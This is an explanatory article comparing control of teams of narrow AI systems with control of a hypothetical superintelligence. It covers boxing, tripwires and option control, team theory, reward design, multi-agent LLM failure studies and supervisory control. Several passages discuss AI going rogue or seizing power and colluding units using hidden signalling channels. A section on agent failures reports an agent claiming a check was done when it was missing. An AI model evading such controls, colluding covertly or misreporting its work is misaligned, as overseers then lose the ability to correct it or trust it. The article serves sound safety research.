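# Controlling teams of narrow AI systems and controlling superintelligent AI

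## What "narrow", "superintelligent" and "control" mean

Controlling an artificial intelligence (AI) system means keeping its behaviour within what its operators intend. A warehouse company, for example, must keep several hundred robots from colliding, blocking aisles or hurting staff, although each robot can do little more than carry shelves. A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, and its operators might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Engineers have decades of experience with fleets of simple machines and none with superintelligence. An important question is therefore whether learning to control many weak, specialised systems that work together also teaches people how to control one system stronger than themselves.

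The question is hard partly because its key terms are ambiguous. "Narrow" can describe what a system is able to do, or only the task it was given. "Control" can mean containing a system or trying to give it good motives.

### Four separate properties

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave superintelligence its usual definition. His 1998 version, quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". A later version, which Bostrom concedes is vague, refers to "many very general cognitive domains". Wilks (2019), a critic of Bostrom, explained in a lecture that the definition has to cover many domains because computers have long outperformed people in single ones, such as arithmetic and chess, and would otherwise already count as superintelligent.

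The definition thus requires both strength at a task and breadth across tasks, and a system can easily have the first without the second. Bostrom (2014) observed in *Superintelligence* that expert chess turned out to need only a surprisingly simple algorithm, without general reasoning. Strength can be uneven even within one game. According to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, a chess engine beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in November 2020 while playing two pawns down. But the same essay gives a position that a human player immediately recognises as a draw, because White's extra pieces can accomplish nothing and Black only has to move his king back and forth. Stockfish, a leading engine, rates White as clearly winning until someone plays the moves out.

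A system can be dangerous without being broad. Critch and Krueger start from the idea of "prepotent" technology rather than superintelligence. A technology is prepotent if it could transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that no group of humans could stop. They give the example of a virus that kills a large animal. The virus is not more intelligent than the animal in any ordinary sense, but it only has to get past the immune system, which is a single specialised problem.

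A third property is the pursuit of goals over time. A chess engine selects moves that lead towards checkmate, and its goal ends with the game. A system that works towards some state of the world for months, revising its plans as it goes, is more worrying for its operators. *The Superintelligence Control Problem* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the researcher Daniel Dewey's explanation that a system can do many tasks better if it takes control of physical resources, including resources that people would rather use for something else. Bostrom's definition does not mention goals, but Critch and Krueger note that his argument that a superintelligence would be unstoppable seems to assume something close to a rational agent. One can at least imagine a superintelligence that only answers questions, though *Thinking inside the box*, a paper on such an "Oracle AI", finds considerable challenges in controlling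 it.

The last property is the number of systems. It is tempting to picture a superintelligence as one machine and a team as something weaker, but Bostrom also describes a collective superintelligence. On the definition in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, this is a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's third chapter, adds that such a collective does best on work that people can split into parts and run in parallel. (The "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, on which general intelligence first appears in a group of systems with complementary skills, starts from a similar thought.)

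Counting AI systems requires deciding where one ends and another begins. Critch and Krueger count systems as separate when each one has fast, rich connections between its own sensors, processors and actuators but only limited connections to the others. By that test, each robot in a warehouse fleet is a separate system. They accept that for some purposes it may be better to treat the whole fleet as one system.

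| Example | Strength at its task | Breadth | Goals over time | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Far above any human, with blind spots | One game | Until the game ends | One |
| Fleet of warehouse robots | Dependable, seldom superhuman | Moving goods | From one order to the next | Tens to thousands |
| Team of language-model agents | From poor to better than experts, depending on the task | Wide in every unit, even where the job is small | For the length of a project | A few to many |
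| Hypothetical superintelligence | Far above the best humans | Nearly all cognitive tasks | Usually assumed to be long, though the definition is silent | Usually assumed to be one |

The second and last rows differ in all four properties. If a method works on the robots but fails on the superintelligence, we can't tell from that comparison alone which difference was responsible. The third row helps because a team of language-model agents has many members, like a fleet of robots, and each member has some of the breadth of the hypothetical superintelligence.

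### Narrow ability and narrow role

Bostrom distinguished systems with a narrow range of abilities from systems that can solve problems more generally. In 2014 he could class essentially every system then in use as narrow, but that is no longer true. He also reported a common view that understanding language as well as an adult does is an "AI-complete" problem, meaning that it is about as hard as building human-level intelligence. On this view, anyone who solved it would already have a general system or be a short step from one. Large language models fit that view fairly well, since models trained on text can also write programs, solve mathematical problems and plan.

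A narrow system, such as a chess engine, can do only one task or a small family of tasks. A narrow role is a restricted job for a system with general abilities, such as a language model told to review computer code and do nothing else.

Most agent teams in 2026 consist of general models in narrow roles. A developer runs several copies of one general model and gives each copy its own instructions, tools and permissions. One copy, the orchestrator, divides and assigns the work, another writes code, and another tests it. Developers build teams this way mostly for convenience. It costs far less than training a separate specialist for every job, and a general model handles unforeseen requests better.

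An AI system can be far more capable than its assigned job requires. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement of September 2026, OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. OpenAI also claims leading results in cybersecurity, although the public version refuses advanced requests in that field. A copy of such a model that is used only to sort customer complaints still has the same abilities.

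This difference matters a lot for control. No instruction, mistake or attacker can make a chess engine write malicious software, because the engine cannot write software at all. A system with a narrow role is limited by its training, instructions and permissions, which operators have to maintain. If these limits fail, nothing keeps the general system to its job. Evidence about fleets of narrow machines therefore does not automatically apply to teams of language-model agents, even when both are organised the same way.

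### Limiting what a system can do, or shaping what it wants

Control in the broad sense includes every way of keeping a system's behavior in line with its operators' intentions, whether by shaping its goals or limiting its options. Alignment is the part of control that shapes goals. An aligned system tries to do what its operators intend.

Critch and Krueger use the word "control" more narrowly, for one of three human abilities that successful delegation requires. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do, and instruction is conveying what it should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when the other two have broken down, for instance by shutting the system off, repairing it or taking it apart. In a review of Bostrom's book, the science writer Brian Clegg thought that writers on superintelligence underrate this last resort, since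 people could always cut the electricity, if necessary at the power station. He is plainly right about a robot fleet. But Critch and Krueger point out that some machines, including the internet, have no owner and no easy off switch, and an AI system running on computers in many countries would be more like the internet than the fleet.

Bostrom calls the broad task the control problem. He compares it with the old difficulty of a sponsor who wants an employee to carry out the sponsor's wishes, except that the sponsor is now a developer and the employee is a machine. He sorts the possible methods into capability control, which limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which determines what it wants. *Superintelligence 13*, a summary of the relevant chapter, lists these forms of capability control:

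- Boxing reduces the system's contact with the outside world. Some contact has to remain or the system is useless, and small leaks are hard to close.
- Incentive methods arrange the surroundings so that cooperation pays. A designer might, for example, discount future rewards so steeply that no long-term plot is worth the short-term risk of detection.
- Stunting limits the system's faculties or its information. Too little stunting leaves it dangerous and too much leaves it useless, and a strong system may infer a great deal from very little.
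- Tripwires are tests that operators run without the system's knowledge, sometimes with bait, and that shut it down if it crosses a line.

Bostrom also lists four forms of motivation selection. Developers can write the system's goals or rules down directly, give it only modest ambitions, specify a procedure by which it works out the right values for itself, or start from a mind whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent. Whichever they choose, they have to act early. An article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives Bostrom's reason, which is that once an AI is superintelligent, it may hold a decisive advantage over humans and nobody may be able to constrain it.

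The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar division between options and motivations in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*. In his model, an AI "goes rogue" when its best rogue option is better, by its own values, than its best cooperative option. Option control holds those values fixed and changes the options. Operators can block rogue options, make them less likely to succeed, or make cooperation more rewarding. What a system can get away with depends on its capabilities and its environment, including whoever is watching it. Carlsmith gives the example of a prison, where guards provide oversight and bars provide more static protection.

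Carlsmith's terms are more exact than Bostrom's, because Bostrom classes boxing and incentives as capability control even though neither changes a system's abilities. Separating capability from environment also helps in comparing teams of narrow systems with a superintelligence, because a narrow system's capabilities are already heavily restricted. A full superintelligence is by definition vastly better than humans at all cognitive tasks, which, as Carlsmith observes, rules out any restriction incompatible with that. He adds that degrees of capability still count, because it may matter how good a superintelligence is at hacking compared with the defences that weaker AI systems put up. But the safety that comes from a chess engine's narrowness is largely unavailable for a superintelligence, so operators would have to rely mainly on the system's environment and motives.

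In a companion essay, Carlsmith describes a problem with AI motives that he calls "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can't directly check that an AI would refuse a real chance to seize power without giving it one. They can only train and test it in safe situations and hope that its good behaviour extends to dangerous ones. Carlsmith does not think this is hopeless in principle, because a person can be confident that a close friend would not kill him even though the friend has never had the opportunity. Operators of warehouse robots seldom face this problem, because a robot that fails a test may only knock over a shelf, and they can try again. A method is scalable if it keeps working as systems improve, without requiring new insights. Whether a method is scalable depends a good deal on how long operators can keep learning from mistakes in this way.

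### One operator, many systems, one goal

Critch and Krueger classify delegation by the number of humans and the number of AI systems, listing the humans first. In single/single delegation, one person, or one institution united enough to act as one, hands a task to one AI system. In single/multi delegation, one such principal hands a task to several systems. In multi/single and multi/multi delegation, several principals with different wishes delegate to one system or to several. A narrow team with one operator is a single/multi case. The textbook superintelligence is a single/single case, and in 2020 Critch and Krueger found that most technical work on catastrophic risks from AI had dealt with cases of that form. They doubted that such a case would last, because once somebody can delegate effectively to one powerful system, others will want a share in controlling it, its makers will have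 reason to sell copies, and competitors will have reason to build their own.

The formalism that Critch and Krueger recommend, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), shows how a shared goal removes rivalry within a team. Each of $n$ units observes only part of the situation and chooses its own action $a_i$. A single reward $R(s, a_1, \ldots, a_n)$, where $s$ is the state of the world, scores all the actions together. Because no unit has a score of its own, none can gain at another's expense. However, the model assumes that the goal is shared. An operator who pastes the same goal into the instructions of ten language-model agents has not thereby ensured that all ten pursue it.

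Even a truly shared goal may be the wrong one. Critch and Krueger quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory bankrupts its owner by making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, and ten factories sharing the same goal would bankrupt him faster.

Coordinating the units also remains a problem. Critch and Krueger argue that instructing $N$ units involves more than instructing $N$ separate systems to serve the same person, because units that each do their job well can still interfere with one another. Someone has to divide up the responsibilities and decide how much freedom each unit keeps. One solution is a coordinator, a unit that only communicates with the others and takes no action in the world.

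The systems' collective behaviour can also surprise their operators. Critch and Krueger worry that machines could coordinate badly and together pollute or use up resources, or coordinate unexpectedly well, to the point where they could bargain collectively with states or large corporations.

Simple programs can produce surprising results together even when they share no goal. The best-known example is the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010. As Bostrom recounts, a large investor started an algorithm that sold futures contracts at a rate tied to how easily the market seemed to be absorbing them. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, which the algorithm used as a measure of the market's health, so it sold faster. At the lowest point, share values had fallen by a trillion dollars. Prices steadied after an automatic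 circuit breaker halted trading in the contract for five seconds.

Bostrom calls the threat from these programs "fundamentally different" from the one he fears from superintelligence, since none of them was particularly intelligent. He still draws lessons from the episode for superintelligence. One is that a program will keep acting on a sensible-seeming assumption even when it is no longer true. Another is that some failures happen too fast for human supervisors to respond, so an automatic safety mechanism has to be in place before anything goes wrong.

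## Giving many narrow systems one goal

Units that share a goal can still fail to coordinate, because each has only part of the information. Suppose two warehouse robots earn points only for orders that leave the building on time. Each has readings only from its own battery and its own aisle, so they may both drive to the same packing station or both leave it unattended.

### One payoff, separate information

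The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory for problems like this one, with firms and offices in mind. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2014) defines a team as a group of agents who act together to optimise a common cost but may not share all their information.

*Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (2021) sets the problem out formally. Let $\xi$ stand for everything uncertain about the world. Unit $i$ observes only $y_i = \eta_i(\xi)$, which is some part or blurred version of $\xi$, and a rule $\gamma_i$ turns that observation into an action $u_i = \gamma_i(y_i)$. The designer chooses all $N$ rules in advance so as to minimise the expected common cost

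$$J(\gamma_1,\ldots,\gamma_N) = \mathbb{E}\big[\kappa(u_1,\ldots,u_N,\xi)\big].$$

A set of rules is team-optimal if no other set has a lower expected cost. It is person-by-person optimal if nobody can lower the expected cost by changing only one unit's rule. Every team optimum is also person-by-person optimal, but *On Team Decision Problems with Nonclassical Information Structures* (2021) notes that the second condition is not generally enough to find the team optimum. For example, two robots must meet to hand over goods. Meeting at the wide door earns 10 points, meeting at the narrow door earns 5, and missing each other earns nothing. If both currently go to the narrow door, switching either robot alone loses 5 points, so an engineer who tunes one robot at a time will leave them there.

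Radner proved in 1962 that this trap disappears if the cost is smooth and strictly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point, and no unit's action affects what another observes. A person-by-person optimum is then also the team optimum. If the cost is also quadratic and the uncertainties are normally distributed, simple linear rules are good enough.

Marschak and Radner also treated information as something to design. According to *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026), they analysed the trade-off between complete and timely information. A fleet manager faces the same trade-off when choosing between a full map of the warehouse that is ten seconds old and a current but partial one.

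### Planning over many steps

Robots act again and again, and each action changes what happens next. The Dec-POMDP, the single-reward model that Critch and Krueger recommend, extends the team problem to this case. In full, it has these parts:

- $S$ is the set of states the world can be in, such as every possible arrangement of robots and shelves, and $s_0$ is the state at the start.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to unit $i$.
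- $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ is the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the units take actions $a_1$ to $a_n$.
- $R(s, a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ is the single reward for the whole team.
- $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations that unit $i$ can receive.
- $O(o_1, \ldots, o_n \mid a_1, \ldots, a_n, s')$ is the probability that the units receive observations $o_1$ to $o_n$ after those actions have led to $s'$.
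- $T$ is the number of steps.

A unit never sees the state itself, so its policy has to specify an action for every sequence of observations it might have received. The number of possible policies grows very fast. Suppose a unit has 2 actions and 2 possible observations, and makes its first move before observing anything. Over 3 steps it can face $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$ sequences, and with 2 choices for each there are $2^7 = 128$ policies.

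| Steps | Histories per unit | Policies per unit | Joint policies for two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1.1 billion |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

A large number of policies doesn't prove that a problem is hard, since a clever method may not need to check them all. A single unit with poor sensors also has 2.1 billion policies at 5 steps. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proved that teams are harder, a result other researchers were already citing a decade earlier. For one agent that sees the full state, planning is P-complete, which means a computer can do it in time polynomial in the problem's size. For one agent with partial observations, it is PSPACE-complete, which is probably much harder. For two or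 more agents with separate observations, it is NEXP-complete, or as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No polynomial-time method for it can exist, and an exact method most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

Their proof shows that the difficulty comes from the units not sharing what they see. They took a puzzle already known to be NEXP-complete, deciding whether square tiles of given types can cover a huge grid so that all neighbours match, and turned it into a game for two units. The environment picks two grid positions at random and shows one to each unit. Each unit then names a tile for its own position without knowing the other's. If the positions coincide, the tiles must be identical, and if they are adjacent, the tiles must fit together. A single planner who saw both positions would need only two suitable tiles,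 but the separated units can be sure of success only if they have agreed beforehand on a correct tiling of the entire grid.

The result concerns exact solutions in the worst case, which engineers can often avoid by how they arrange the work. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) examines teams whose observations jointly reveal the full state and whose units do not affect one another's surroundings or observations. For these teams the problem is NP-complete, which is still hard but much less so. If the team also has one common goal state and every action costs the same, the problem is P-complete, like the ordinary single-agent problem. Giving each robot its own zone also helps, since it makes most of what one robot does irrelevant to the others.

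### Signalling through actions

Radner's conditions excluded cases in which one unit's action changes what another observes. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen showed how much this exclusion matters, using an example with only two controllers that each act once.

Suppose that a pallet stands on a rail at a random distance $x_0$ from the middle, following a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The first robot measures $x_0$ exactly and moves the pallet by $u_1$, at an energy cost of $k^2u_1^2$. The pallet is now at $x_1 = x_0 + u_1$. The second robot has a poor camera, which reports $y = x_1 + v$, where the error $v$ has a standard deviation of 1. It reaches for position $u_2$ and pays for the square of its miss. The shared cost is

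$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[k^2u_1^2 + (x_1 - u_2)^2\big].$$

Unlike in Radner's result, the best rules here are not linear, even though everything in the problem is linear, quadratic or normally distributed. Take $\sigma = 5$ and $k = 0.2$. The best pair of linear rules has a cost of 0.96. In one such pair, the first robot barely moves the pallet, and the second robot's accuracy is limited by its camera's error. In another, equally good, the first robot uses a lot of energy to drag the pallet almost to the middle.

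If the first robot pushes the pallet to $+5$ whenever it starts right of the middle and to $-5$ whenever it starts left, the average energy cost is $2 - 2\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.404$. By moving the pallet, the first robot in effect signals to the second where to reach. The second robot only has to distinguish two spots, which are ten times as far apart as the camera's typical error, so it almost never misses. The total cost therefore stays at about 0.404, less than half that of the best linear rules.

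The best rules for this small problem have proved hard to find. *Deterministic Team Problems with Signaling Incentive* (2012) still described the optimal solution as unknown. In *Numerical Evaluation of Exact Person-by-Person Optimal Nonlinear Control Strategies*, Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2020) computed non-linear rules that are optimal person by person, the weaker of the two standards. Researchers are still extending the problem, for example to more stages in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (2026).

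An operator who wants to know what units communicate to each other therefore has to watch their actions as well as their messages. In this case the hidden channel helps the operator, but colluding units could also use one.

### Paying each unit for its own contribution

Engineers cannot work out every rule in advance for a large fleet, so they often let the units learn from rewards. Units learn slowly from the most obvious reward, the team's score $G$, because of the credit assignment problem: a unit cannot easily tell how its own choices affected the score. Suppose that 99 other robots each add an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1 to the score. Their combined contribution then has a standard deviation of about 10, which makes the effect of one robot's choice hard to detect.

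David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer's solution was to reward each unit with the difference it makes:

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}),$$

where $z$ describes what all the units do and $z_{-i}$ is the same situation with unit $i$ taken out. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* this appears as the "wonderful life utility", because it compares the world with one in which the unit had never existed.

Suppose a team of three robots earns one point for each distinct shelf that its robots serve. Robots A and B both stand at shelf 1, and C stands at shelf 2, so the team's score is $G = 2$. Without A, the team would still score 2, because B covers the same shelf, so $D_A = 2 - 2 = 0$. Likewise, $D_B = 0$. Without C, the team would score only 1, so $D_C = 2 - 1 = 1$. If A moves to the empty shelf 3, $G$ rises to 3 and $D_A$ becomes $3 - 2 = 1$. A cruder scheme that gave each robot a point for standing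 at any shelf would reward A equally in both places, so A would have no reason to move.

Whatever $G$ is, a unit that raises its own $D_i$ while the others stay as they are also raises $G$. The term $G(z_{-i})$ contains nothing that unit $i$ does, so it stays the same when unit $i$ changes its action. If the situation moves from $z$ to $z'$, then

$$D_i(z') - D_i(z) = G(z') - G(z).$$

Wolpert and Tumer call a reward with this property factored. The shared score is also trivially factored. But according to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, the difference reward is usually far easier to learn from than the shared score, because the subtraction removes much of what the other units contribute.

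The condition that the others stay as they are matters. If A and B move to shelf 3 at the same time, each expecting to gain a point, the team still scores 2 and both still earn nothing. The designer must also estimate what the team would have scored without the unit, which is much harder for members of a software project than for shelves. If $G$ is badly chosen, a difference reward trains the fleet toward the wrong goal just as efficiently.

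### Learning who contributes what

In value decomposition, a computer learns each unit's contribution. Developers train the units together, using a program with access to every unit's observations, then let each unit act on its own observations alone. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the program learns a value $Q_{tot}$ for each combination of actions and a separate value $Q_i$ for each unit's own action. After training, each unit picks the action with the highest $Q_i$.

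That works only if the individually best actions together form the best combination. *NQMIX* (Chen, 2021) describes the two standard ways to ensure this. In value decomposition networks (VDN), $Q_{tot}$ is the sum of the $Q_i$. A later method, QMIX, allows any way of combining the $Q_i$ in which raising one never lowers $Q_{tot}$. But as *QMIX* (2018) acknowledges, neither form can exactly represent a task in which a unit's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment.

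A table of payoffs that has become a standard test in this field shows the problem. Here it has a story added, about two robots at a heavy rack:

| | B lifts | B waits | B recharges |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A lifts** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **A waits** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **A recharges** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Lifting together earns 8 points, and a robot that lifts alone tips the rack over. If the robots try all nine combinations equally often during training, lifting earns each of them $(8 - 12 - 12)/3 \approx -5.3$ on average, while waiting earns $(-12 + 0 + 0)/3 = -4$. A learner that adds up separate values will rate waiting above lifting for both robots, and the pair will never lift the rack. According to *Weighted QMIX* (2020), QMIX also selects the wrong actions on this table and can value the best combination at −12 instead of 8. Once both robots are waiting, they are stuck at a person-by-person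 optimum, like the pair at the narrow door. A difference reward would not get them to lift, because either robot would lose 12 points by lifting alone.

Such payoffs are not rare. *QTRAN* (2019) reports tests on 310 random games of this size. VDN and QMIX failed to learn the best actions in more than half of the games that did not meet QMIX's condition. QTRAN, a less restricted method, found the best actions in all 310. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) likewise recovered the true payoffs after dropping the restriction. However, games with nine outcomes are an easy test, and Chen considers QTRAN's performance on complex tasks unsatisfactory.

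### When adding language-model agents helps

Developers of language-model teams seldom use these methods. They write the goal into each agent's instructions and let the agents exchange messages. These agents are general systems in narrow roles, but the team-theory problem is the same because each agent works from its own context and has only the information about the rest of the team that is passed to it.

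*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison so far. The study tested nine models from three companies on six benchmarks, each as a single agent and in four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers together. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, decentralised teams debated among themselves, and hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and debate. Each team used the same total amount of computation as the single agent, so that no team could do better just by using more.

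| Task | Single agent's score | Best team's change | Worst team's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 0.318 | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 0.522 | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | −39% | −70% |

Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but results varied enormously. Financial analysis divides well, because one agent can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which depends on the one before. When a centralised team divided up the task, one agent looked up a recipe that was available instantly, another checked an inventory that all the agents could already see, and only the third did useful work.

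Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their table contains exceptions in both directions. Decentralised teams improved on the single agent in office tasks, even though it already scored 0.629, and centralised teams did much worse than it in command-line tasks, even though it scored only 0.344. If the tendency holds for newer and stronger models, though, teams will be worth using on fewer tasks.

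The same researchers estimate that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures need more caution as evidence that an orchestrator is an excellent safeguard, because they come from the extra work visible in execution records. When errors are measured by the share of tasks failed, teams made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many as single agents. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification no longer predicted performance.

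Two AI agents can do worse than one at developing software. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of two agents one feature to add to the same program. The features were compatible, but building them usually meant changing overlapping code. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The test is harsh because the agents could exchange messages but could not look at each other's code, which human programmers normally do.

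On the web-development tasks in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), the amount of text processed per agent fell until a team had about eight members and then rose, while the total kept growing. The study shows when adding agents is efficient, but the most efficient team size may not produce the best work.

### Why language-model teams fail

Lack of information causes much of the trouble, as team theory would predict. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *TeamGym*. For each of a set of decision problems from law, finance, medicine and software, they identified the smallest set of facts needed for a correct decision. They then compared a single model that had all these facts with a team whose members had the same facts divided among them. Dividing the facts lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points across eight models.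 The success rate fell by another 19.9 points when the members also had to find their facts in longer documents.

More communication does not always help. On a set of tax problems, Park and colleagues included team members who had documents to read but none of the necessary facts. The teams succeeded 21.2% of the time. When the researchers deleted those members' messages and reran only the final decision, success rose to 68.9%. In *CooperBench*, agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication. This reduced direct conflicts between their edits but did not significantly raise success, because the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but not on what the code should do.

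Groups of people have similar difficulties. *Consilience* (2026) cites a review of experiments in which each group member held some private clues. The groups spent much more of their discussion on what everybody knew than on the clues only one person had, and they found the right answer less often than groups with full information.

Copies of one model can fail to coordinate with each other. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), agents that played cooperative games turn by turn often followed implicit policies that were incompatible with those of their own copies. Agents that wrote out a joint plan for all the roles as a program did considerably better. The program specified in advance what each player would do, much as the designer does in team theory.

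Other failures have little to do with coordination. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the problems in 1,642 execution records from seven team frameworks into 14 types. A language model did most of the sorting, after the researchers checked that it largely agreed with human experts. The agents' most common problems were repeating finished steps (15.7%), acting against their own stated reasoning (13.2%), failing to notice that the task was complete (12.4%) and disregarding the task's requirements (11.8%). About 44% of the problems fell under system design, 32% under misalignment between agents, and 24% under poor checking of the result. "Misalignment" here means that the agents worked together poorly, not that they had bad goals.

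Some failures are even more basic. *MASLab* (2025) reports that, for one team framework running on a fairly small model, more than half of the errors on a mathematics benchmark were answers in the wrong format. Such errors should become rarer as models improve, and most of the models that Cemri and colleagues studied are now well behind the best. But they doubt that better models will be enough, and they showed that better design helps even when the underlying model stays the same. Clearer roles raised one team's success rate by 9.4%, and an added check of the result against the overall objective raised it by 15.6%.

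Training can also help. Park and colleagues trained a small model to act as both orchestrator and team member, and rewarded it only for the quality of the final decision. On contract problems its score rose from about 12% to 22%, and the orchestrator learned to question every member, though it wasn't rewarded for this. On a different kind of contract it still questioned every member, but its score barely rose, from 5.1% to 5.6%.

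### Inability, missing information and opposition

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents that fail "incompetently", because they are unreliable, from agents that "fail competently" while strategically pursuing their own goals. Only the second kind oppose their controllers. Witsenhausen's robots follow whatever rules the designer gives them, and the pair that never lifts the rack has learned what its training taught it. The repeated steps and badly formatted answers in language-model teams also look like inability.

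A few failures sound more sinister than they are. Cemri and colleagues classified 0.85% of the failures they found as "information withholding". In their example, an agent in charge of a phone did not tell its supervisor what format a username needed, the supervisor did not ask, and the logins kept failing. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed collaborations and attributed 32% of them to broken commitments. In one, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines of the code and later reported the work as done, but the check was missing from the merged program. A human colleague who did that might be lying, but nothing suggests that the agent had anything to gain. The most common cause, at 42%, was that an agent carried on as if its partner's clearly announced work did not exist.

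These researchers were looking for what went wrong, not for hidden aims, and an agent that deliberately withheld a fact could leave much the same record as one that never realised the fact was needed. But the repairs give some indirect evidence about the agents' aims. Clearer roles, better questions and an extra check would help less if team members were working against the operator, since they could use the added information for their own ends. Operators cannot always wait to learn from failures in this way. A badly coordinated robot can injure someone before anyone has improved its instructions, so operators of physical fleets also rely on external supervisors that block dangerous actions whatever the cause.

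## Enforcing safety limits on a team of machines

Difference rewards and value decomposition shape what the units of a team try to do. A supervisor outside the team limits what can happen without changing the units' aims. If a barrier keeps two carts from meeting in a narrow corridor, it doesn't matter whether a cart tries to enter because of an old map, a badly chosen reward or, in principle, a wish to crash. Engineers can therefore prove that some teams will obey a safety rule without trusting the units' goals, but the proof requires a list of everything the machines and their surroundings could do.

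### Supervisors that can only block

Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control theory in the 1980s for systems such as factories, traffic and computer networks, where the order of separate events matters most, for example whether a part arrives before or after a machine breaks down. In *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) recall that an anonymous reviewer of a paper on the theory wrote that finite automata, the diagrams of states and transitions on which it relies, "have no place in control engineering". A third journal eventually accepted the paper.

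Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, call the controlled system the plant and describe it by the set $L$ of all event sequences it could produce. The supervisor can disable the controllable events, $\Sigma_c$, at any time, but not the uncontrollable events, $\Sigma_u$, such as a breakdown or a lost message. After every event, it chooses which controllable events to disable next based on the sequence so far. The plant alone determines which of the remaining events occurs, as Reniers and Cai (2024) note in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*.

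An engineer writes the safety rule as a set $K$ of permitted sequences. Let $\overline{K}$ stand for all the beginnings of those sequences, including the complete sequences themselves. A supervisor can enforce the rule only if $K$ is controllable:

$$\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq \overline{K}.$$

In words, whenever an uncontrollable event could follow the beginning of a permitted sequence, adding that event must still give the beginning of a permitted sequence. Otherwise an event that nobody can stop could break the rule. Ramadge and Wonham proved that the condition is also sufficient, provided that $K$ is not empty and contains every beginning of its sequences.

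Suppose two carts share a single-lane corridor. Cart 1 can enter ($e_1$) and leave ($x_1$), and cart 2 can do the same ($e_2$, $x_2$). Each cart alternates between entering and leaving, and $L$ contains every way of interleaving their movements. The carts must never be in the corridor together. A stop signal at each entrance makes $e_1$ and $e_2$ controllable. Nothing can stop a cart from leaving, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncontrollable.

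| Position of the carts | Possible next events | What the supervisor disables |
|---|---|---|
| Both outside | $e_1$, $e_2$ | Nothing |
| Only cart 1 inside | $x_1$, $e_2$ | $e_2$ |
| Only cart 2 inside | $e_1$, $x_2$ | $e_1$ |

This rule is controllable because the only events the supervisor cannot prevent are exits, and an exit never puts a second cart in the corridor.

Now suppose that cart 2 does not respond to the stop signal, which makes $e_2$ uncontrollable. The sequence $e_1$ is permitted, but the supervisor cannot prevent $e_2$ from following it. Since $e_1e_2$ breaks the rule, the condition fails. To guarantee that the carts stay apart, the supervisor has to keep cart 1 out permanently, even when the corridor is empty, because cart 2 might drive in at any moment. If cart 1 does not respond to its signal either, no supervisor can guarantee that they stay apart.

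An engineer could repair the system by adding a gate further back that does stop cart 2. After passing the gate, cart 2 may enter the corridor at any time, so the supervisor keeps the gate shut while cart 1 is in the corridor. Once cart 2 passes the gate, the supervisor holds cart 1 back until cart 2 has left the corridor. Reniers and Cai instead let the supervisor force certain events that pre-empt uncontrollable ones. Here that could be an emergency brake that always acts before cart 2 reaches the corridor.

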